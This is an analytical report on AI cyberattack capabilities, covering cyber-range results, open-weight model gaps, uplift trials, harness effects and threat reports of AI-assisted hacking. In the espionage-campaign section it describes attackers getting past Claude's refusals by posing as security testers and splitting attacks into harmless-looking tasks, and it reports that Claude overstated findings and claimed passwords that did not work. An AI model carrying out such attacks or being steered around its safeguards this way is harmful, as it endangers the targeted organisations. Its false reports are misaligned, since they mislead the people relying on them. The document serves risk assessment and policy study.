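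Other tests have run out of hard tasks too. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used public benchmark. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers support. He told a House subcommittee in June that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score too high to be told apart.

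Tests are harder when they use newer vulnerabilities. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym.

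The success rate may have dropped from 100% to 39% because the model had seen discussions of the older flaws during training, or because the recent flaws are harder to exploit. The lower score is more useful for policy, because attackers do the most damage in the weeks after a flaw becomes public, when many owners have not yet installed the patch. A 39% success rate on recent flaws would still be very useful to a criminal, who needs only one exploit that works on the chosen victim.

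### Attacks on simulated networks

Finding one flaw is a small part of most attacks, so AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can plan and carry out a long series of steps across a network. Its main range in early 2026, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

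In late 2025, models still did badly on work of this kind. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, on an earlier range, they increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the second or third. In spring 2026, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model AISI had seen complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the sort of computer network that runs a factory or power plant.

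GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI saw this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. A rule that restricted only Anthropic's model would therefore have left a similarly capable model on the market.

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones 3 times out of 10. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no earlier model had completed that range.

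Both ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. The model started with access to the network, so the tests skipped the initial break-in. The networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alert. The results show that a model could often take over a small, weakly protected network once it had access. That is a concern for a clinic with no security staff, but the results are weak evidence about whether a model could take over a bank's network.

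Results on the ranges understate the danger in one respect, because most serious attackers would spend more on each attempt than AISI did. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap in the narrow suite. A run of that size cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and AISI found that performance would probably keep improving with a bigger budget.

### Ranges with defences

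AISI spent much of 2026 building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that automatically defends each machine. Unlike the designers of The Last Ones, Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately build in a way for attackers to get through.

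On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to hold out for much longer.

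Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of a high success rate, despite the small sample. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect record would occur less than one time in twenty. In the median run, GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The testers gave the models a goal and no other guidance. Zorz reports that the models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Critics' claim that AI only speeds up the use of tools attackers already have therefore no longer holds, at least for models of this class.

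AISI attached many caveats to the result, some of them serious. A configuration error gave the models an easier starting position than the designers intended. The testers had turned off one of Windows's security features because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment found in most companies' systems. The lack of old equipment could have made the attack easier or harder, since such equipment may confuse an attacker but also tends to contain forgotten weaknesses.

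The most important gap is that no person or AI responded to alarms from Zero Energy's protective software, which ran automatically. The median run lasted 15 hours, long enough for a competent security team to notice something and disconnect the affected machines.

An evaluation by the security company Irregular also suggests that this gap matters a lot. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. The average success rate for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, and the rate for simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%. The two models were nearly equal at evading detection, with rates of 52% and 51%. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

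If these results carry over to real networks, the new models have become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at hiding. Organisations that watch their networks closely would then be safer than the Zero Energy result implies, though no public test has yet tested these models against a human security team. The result is more worrying for organisations that rely on automatic protection alone, as most small ones probably do.

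AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, whereas an ordinary customer would have to get around them. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Testing without safeguards is still the right way to learn what someone who stole the model could do, or what criminals could do once an equally capable open-weight model exists.

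Companies already base decisions on these tests. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models, according to Constantin. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

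None of these tests measures uplift, so even a perfect score on Zero Energy does not show how much the models would help a skilled criminal.

### How far open-weight models trail

To measure the gap between open and closed models, AISI tests an open-weight model, finds the earliest closed models that did about as well, and counts the months between the release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

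The narrow tasks give the lower estimates of the gap between open and closed models. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at the time for cyber work, matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

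This gap gives defenders who can use a new closed model 4 to 7 months to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool that nobody monitors. This was the reasoning behind giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first.

The value of the preparation time depends on how fast defenders work. If an organisation needs three months to find flaws, patch them and test its systems, it finishes one to four months before attackers get the capability. If it needs eight months, attackers get the capability before it finishes, even if the gap is seven months. An organisation without access to the closed model gets no head start in finding flaws, although it still benefits when its software suppliers use the model and issue patches.

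By December the gap had broadly held, but open models had become much more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with an Anthropic model from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The test used three of AISI's new ranges, which have basic controls such as real-time antivirus, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*.

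On a small corporate network called Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model completed Zero Energy. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42 and that the model refused none of the tasks. The results make a large gap between the two models unlikely, but there were too few successes to show that Kimi is the better hacker.

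Moonshot said it cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights, to make the model less dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi might have scored higher otherwise, but it still matched a model whose developer tightly restricts access. Removing some training data therefore seems a weak substitute for controlling who uses a model, perhaps because so much of hacking is ordinary programming skill.

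Martin reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Adding 4 to 7 months to GPT-6.2 Astra's launch in November 2026 gives a date between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi's results suggest that they can, although the best closed models still outperform the best open one on Zero Energy.

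Even a constant gap in months can mean a large difference in ability. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that trails the leader by 4 to 7 months can handle tasks only about 36% to 55% as long. Open models may partly make up for this by being cheap. On The Last Ones, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro did not get as far through the range as Sonnet 4.5.

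The gap may also depend on how well closed developers protect their models. Meserole warned the subcommittee about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The new model gains the stronger one's abilities but not its safeguards. If open models catch up mainly through distillation, closed developers could lengthen the preparation time by detecting and blocking it. Meserole did not say how much of the catching up comes from distillation, and the Forum's members have a commercial interest in stopping it.

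The measurements support the critics' claim that criminals can wait a few months for an open model. Even a perfect rule on closed models would therefore delay the spread of a new capability by about half a year, unless governments could also slow open-weight releases.

### Trend or jump

Meserole told Congress that the cyber abilities of the 2026 models continued a trend of several years and "should not have come as a surprise". Governments, by contrast, reacted to the models as if something had suddenly changed.

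His first piece of evidence is a forecast from early 2025, when researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%, only slightly above the forecast. His second is the record of AI systems finding real vulnerabilities. One system found a flaw in a widely used database in 2024. In spring 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found 15 zero-days with the models of the time, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 vulnerabilities by that summer.

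The SWE-bench evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the test measures programming rather than cyberattacks. Its scores also cannot exceed 100%, so the rise from 80% to 93% looks modest even though it means the models failed about two-thirds less often. The list of vulnerabilities shows a steady rise up to 2025, but Meserole gave no comparable count for the 2026 models, so the list cannot show whether those models continued the trend.

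AISI's measurements on cyber tasks suggest the opposite. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke clearly from both of its trends, and AISI called their gains among the largest it had seen since testing began. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Both views may be right about different measures. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's software results, the doubling time fell only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4. The model was close to the trend in software engineering but far above it in cyber tasks. AISI could not measure how far above, because its suite had no tasks long enough to find the model's limit.

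Steady progress can also look sudden on a cyber range, because small gains on each step compound over a long attack. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would complete the range 3 times in 10, and one at 98.4% would complete it 6 times in 10.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show the same pattern more sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored between 85% and 94% on Irregular's tests of separate skills, except for evasion. It never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. A government that had watched only the Zero Energy results would have had no warning of this jump.

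The dispute therefore matters more for how governments should monitor AI capabilities than for whether they should act, because steady progress that doubles capabilities every few months leads to dangerous models about as surely as a sudden jump does. If Meserole is right, governments can forecast dangerous capabilities and prepare for them, provided they track tests that give credit for partial progress. If AISI's break from the trend turns out to be typical, forecasts will not be enough, and someone will need to test each frontier model before its release.

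## Experiments comparing attackers with and without AI

AISI's scores do not measure uplift, which also depends on what the attacker could have done without the model. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks in a test. A skilled criminal who already solves 78% of them with free tools may gain almost nothing. A novice who solves none could gain a lot, but only if they know what to ask for, notice wrong answers and get past the model's refusals.

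A high score also does not mean that criminals will use the model. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) cite the decade researchers spent on "adversarial examples", images subtly altered to fool recognition software. The attacks worked in the laboratory, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using them to do harm. They expect attackers to adopt AI where it cuts costs, needs little expertise, or helps them reach more victims or avoid detection.

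### What a fair comparison needs

A trial that gives AI to only some of its participants measures uplift as a difference:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Researchers can learn little from these experiments unless they randomly assign who gets the AI. If participants choose for themselves, the most motivated or skilled may choose AI, and the measured effect of the AI will then include the effect of their motivation or skill. The comparison group also needs the ordinary tools an attacker would have, such as a search engine, and the task has to resemble a real attack.

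*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a good example from biology. Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the web during eight weeks of laboratory work, but only one could also use AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

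The realism of the task may matter a great deal. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another biology study, in which 57 novices worked only on computers and were about four times as accurate with AI. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a large gain on computer tasks does not necessarily carry over to laboratory work.

### "Material uplift" without a number

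Several AI companies have promised extra safeguards once a model gives attackers enough uplift, but few say how much is enough. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the companies' thresholds as of January 2026. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools, Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" and Google's to "sufficient uplift".

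The startup Magic is an exception. One of its thresholds is a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking into critical infrastructure. An outsider with a good estimate of the cost without AI could at least try to check whether a model had reached this threshold.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a company hasn't put a number on that risk, it can run a good trial, find that AI gives attackers some help, and still decide for itself whether it has crossed its threshold.

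### Trials with human attackers

Few published trials in cybersecurity compare attackers with and without AI. This is a serious gap, because such trials are the most direct test of the argument's first premise, that AI gives attackers uplift.

In an early experiment, Meta had 62 employees, half of them experts in attacking systems, spend an hour on a simulated attack without AI and then an hour on a similar one with its Llama 3 405B model (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). With AI, novices completed 22% more phases and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. No novice finished a whole attack.

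Volunteers always did the hour without AI first, so practice may have made the model look more useful than it was. Some were also short of time in the second hour, which would have made it look less useful. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested a 2024 chatbot.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the best trial so far, which the research organisation RAND carried out for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three multi-step attacks on practice systems. Half of them could use leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

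On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Most of these estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

This is weak evidence either that the chatbots helped or that they made no difference. If the trial had 40 novices in each group and about half of them succeeded (both figures are invented), the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way, so a measured gain of 18 points would be consistent with anything from a 4-point loss to a 40-point gain. The results on the harder attacks are more informative, because far more of the AI group would have finished them if the chatbots had turned ordinary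 people into capable attackers.

Refusals by the AI may have lowered the results. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. A criminal using an open-weight model that refuses nothing would not have this problem.

Aguirre and colleagues also found that AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. They call this "onboarding" uplift because the early help may have given people the basic skills or the motivation to continue. A trial can easily miss how this kind of uplift affects crime, since the researchers decide how many people take part. For example, if 1,000 would-be attackers each have a 10% chance of success, and AI raises the chance to 12% but also persuades another 1,000 people to try, successful attacks would rise from 100 to 240. A trial would show only that the success rate rose by two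 percentage points.

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* has a larger sample, but no random assignment. It reports on a contest that the security-training company held in November 2025. Of 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted a challenge, 87 solved at least one, compared with 441 of 958 human-only teams. The company advertises a 3.2-fold advantage for AI, but it gets this figure by averaging the ratios for each challenge, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human-only teams, a 1.7-fold advantage.

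Even that figure may partly reflect who chose to enter with AI. The company also sells training in the skills it says employers now need. Still, the AI teams' lead was smaller among the top 5% of teams, which is consistent with both trials, where AI helped weaker attackers more. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

AI can also help novices with defensive work. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-experts became significantly better at spotting intrusions in network data when they worked with a language model. A trial that gives AI only to attackers therefore measures only part of AI's effect on security.

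### What changed when agents replaced chatbots

RAND's trial was out of date soon after it was published. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas people in the original trial had eight hours, and the total cost was less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no real security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

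Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks, but they did not test this by giving the agent to a new group of novices. Some novices might fail to install it, give up when it stalls or be unable to get past a refusal. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low.

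The inference still seems sound for most of these challenges. A novice using a chatbot has to carry out each step, so their lack of skill limits what they can achieve with it. Giving an agent a goal removes most of that limit, so the agent's own score is close to what a novice could achieve with it. On the harder challenges, novices' success rate without AI was close to zero, so the uplift could be nearly 100 percentage points.

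The same reasoning does not apply to experts, who might have solved the challenges anyway. It also applies only to practice systems with known weaknesses and no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include active defenders.

### AI agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic comparison of AI with skilled people. It took place on a university's real computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities. They gave the same task to six existing AI agents and to ARTEMIS, their own harness, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models.

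The researchers compared up to ten hours of work from each entrant. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty. The table shows the best professional, both versions of ARTEMIS and two other harnesses running GPT-5. The ranks cover the 15 entries that reported findings.

| Entrant | Rank | Valid findings | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 of 13 | About $60 (typical US pay) |
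| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2 | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 6 of 11 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 4 of 7 | Not given |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 4 of 5 | Not given |

The version of ARTEMIS that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much per hour as a person. The $18-an-hour version beat only five, and nearly half of its reports were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports. At these rates, ten hours of work cost about $66 per valid finding for the better version of ARTEMIS, $30 for the cheaper one and $87 for the average professional. These figures exclude the time needed to identify false reports.

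Many of ARTEMIS's mistakes came from trouble with graphical interfaces. It once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the website had sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load the page.

Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found all of them. It mainly struggled to notice where to look, which suggests that an expert directing it could achieve more than either alone. Testing that would require comparing experts with AI to experts without it, and this study had neither group.

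The comparison therefore shows that AI could replace some skilled labour, but it does not measure how much AI adds to a skilled attacker. The sample was too small for statistical tests, and the exercise was shorter than real penetration tests, which usually last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, so today's agents would probably do much better.

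### Capability belongs to the model and its harness

GPT-5 ranked 7th, 11th or 15th in the university study, depending on its harness. An ordinary benchmark would have missed most of this difference, because the harness mattered much more when the work was long and the network was large. On Cybench, a set of short security challenges, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance.

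The harness can also affect whether safeguards work. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, refused the university task. ARTEMIS used the same model for much of its work and met no refusals.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tried to separate the model's contribution from that of the system around it. They planted nine weaknesses in a small program and built a system around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards and runs on a laptop. The full system found all nine. The researchers then removed the parts they had built by hand and asked the model to find the weaknesses itself. It found none when it had to prove a flaw by crashing the program, and two when it only had to cite the faulty line of code.

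An evaluator who gave the model nine out of nine would credit it with work done almost entirely by conventional software. An early version of the system reported a perfect score because it read the answers from comments in the program's code.

The experiment used a small program of about 550 lines, and the researchers had refined their system over five versions against the same nine weaknesses. The result is weak evidence about frontier models, which need less help. For example, the two OpenAI models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range built some of their own tools. But Riegler and colleagues cite another study in which one model's success rate on a set of computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness.

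A poor harness can make a dangerous model look harmless, so an uplift trial has to report which harness its participants used. Riegler and colleagues go further and argue that whoever builds a harness should have a duty to assess it.

### When an automated judge gets it wrong

Many tests use one AI model to grade another's answers. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful answers from each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. An automated judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude as successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful content in any of them. The judge had often misclassified well-organised refusals as compliance. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 61% of the attempts as successful, compared with 46% in the manual review.

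A regulator who rejected any model that the judge scored above 30% would have rejected both models, although only one gave answers that could help someone do harm. A test of uplift needs to count help that works, most simply by checking whether the person completes the task.

The manual figure is also uncertain, because a single person read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders, using a published standard that also counts partial compliance, rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's answers harmful. All three still rated GPT-4o much worse. Newer models have replaced both of the models tested, so the percentages don't measure how current models behave.

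### Phishing

Phishing was one of the first areas where researchers tested AI's value to attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite experiments by Heiding and colleagues in 2024 as evidence that language models can write effective phishing emails. Wan and colleagues tested whole conversations the same year, with AI models playing the victims. Human graders gave Llama 3 405B an average of 2.6 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.9 on a five-point scale of persuasiveness. The test did not measure uplift, because it used no human victims and did not compare the models with human fraudsters.

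Even convincing AI-written emails may help attackers little if writing was never the hard part of phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that recorded phishing did not jump after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but fell suddenly in 2023 after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Phishing may have depended more on free addresses than on good writing, though criminals may also have been slow to adopt AI.

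Some scammers may not want better prose. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write implausible messages, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on anyone else. AI would help those scammers mainly by handling the long conversations that follow, and a test of single emails cannot measure that help.

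## Reports of criminals and states using AI in attacks

Threat reports provide evidence that trials cannot about whether real attackers think AI is worth using. They come from the companies that run the models, which can see some of this use in their logs, and from security firms, which find traces of it on machines that hackers have broken into. In February 2024 these companies described AI as helping attackers with routine work, and by November 2026 Google was describing attacks that AI ran alone.

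### Faster work, but nothing new

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described how five state-linked hacking groups had used ChatGPT for help with ordinary tasks. Neither company saw a new kind of attack. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a catalogue of published cases, classes all five as cases of AI assisting a human. In January 2025, Google similarly concluded that its Gemini models helped hackers work faster but gave them no new abilities.

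These reports were the strongest evidence there has been for the counter-argument. State-backed groups had strong reasons to exploit AI and had been able to use ChatGPT for over a year, but the companies watching them saw only productivity gains. A rule on the models of 2024 would probably have prevented little harm. The reports were weaker evidence that AI didn't help hackers at all, because a hacker who does familiar work in half the time can attack more victims. The companies also could not see what hackers did with open-weight models.

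Agents began to change this in 2025. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, described the change in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March, attackers were still copying text out of a chatbot to build malware and phishing messages. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write their tools faster. By September, one group was using it to carry out the attacks.

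In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a regular report by its threat intelligence group, also described a change in how attackers used AI: some malware now used it to alter its own behaviour while running. Not all attackers had made this change. For the last quarter of 2025, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described productivity gains in reconnaissance, tricking people and writing malware.

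### The 2025 espionage campaign

The group that Klein described ran the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. Some press coverage confused targets with breaches. CyberScoop, for example, wrote that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches.

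The hackers told Claude that they were security testers, and their harness split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as breaking in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

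The 80–90% figure leaves out the work of building the harness, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part. But a harness is reusable, so the human share of the work would shrink as the group attacked more organisations. If the harness took 1,000 hours to build (an invented figure), that would be about 33 hours per target for 30 targets and about 3 for 300.

Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. This estimate is the closest thing to a measure of how much AI helped in a real attack, but it comes from one employee, and Anthropic did not say how many hackers took part.

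Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts disputed how much the campaign proved. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other investigators search for the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately, but the public still could not check who the attackers were or how many victims they had. Klein said the attribution rested partly on similarities to earlier Chinese operations and partly on circumstantial details, such as that the hackers kept office hours and took weekends off. China's foreign ministry said the country does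 not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agrees about the tools, which were overwhelmingly open-source. They disagree about whether it matters that a few people can use ordinary tools against 30 organisations at once. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked more usefully which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard software, but Anthropic's report does not answer this.

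Other critics doubted the whole account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it a "marketing stunt". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users could not get the same results. But Anthropic's figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of requests it granted. The harness may also explain why the attackers got different results, as it did when Claude refused the university task in one harness but not in another.

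Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model, and suggested they wanted publicity. This is possible, but Anthropic later caught a Russian espionage group using Claude as well. Both groups may have thought a better model was worth the risk of getting caught.

### A zero-day exploit probably written with AI

Criminals seem to have used AI to develop a zero-day exploit by the spring of 2026. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a group that planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the check that follows the password, in a popular tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google said this was the first time it had found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with the help of AI.

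Google based this belief mainly on the style of the code. The program contained long explanatory notes, detailed help menus and a made-up severity score for the flaw, all typical of code written by a language model. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, but did not think the model was Gemini.

The code's style is good evidence that AI wrote it, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the program. Google also pointed out that the flaw was an error in the software's logic, a kind of error that ordinary scanning tools tend to miss and language models are good at spotting. This makes it more plausible that AI found the flaw, but people find such errors too.

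The exploit may never have harmed anyone. It worked only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. The criminals also made errors that probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google said only that its discovery of the flaw "may have prevented" the planned attack.

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told SiliconANGLE that there were probably many more such exploits. He may well be right, since AI-written code without the telltale style would look like a person's work, but for the same reason nobody can count them. Google did not identify the model, so it is unclear from this case whether a rule on frontier models would have made any difference.

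### What 832 banned accounts did

Single cases are weak evidence of how attackers usually use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies the largest public sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of attackers' techniques.

Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one machine to another inside a network. Most attackers therefore used AI to prepare for attacks rather than to carry them out.

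Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The score adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm the user did or could have done. Someone who built working malware but never used it could score quite high. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

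They also admit that better detection may explain part of the rise. In principle, it could explain the whole rise. Suppose that 300 low-risk and 300 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers in the first half, 33% of those caught would be higher-risk. If it then got better at spotting higher-risk attackers, and caught 255 of them and 200 low-risk ones in the second half, the share would rise to 56% without any change in the attackers.

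Guru and colleagues argue that attackers' behaviour did change. The use of AI to look for accounts inside a network, a step that usually follows a break-in, rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These shifts are small compared with the jump in risk scores. The most common techniques hardly changed, and the median user had Claude help with 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The study provides good evidence of what attackers asked Claude to do, but only weak evidence of how fast the danger grew.

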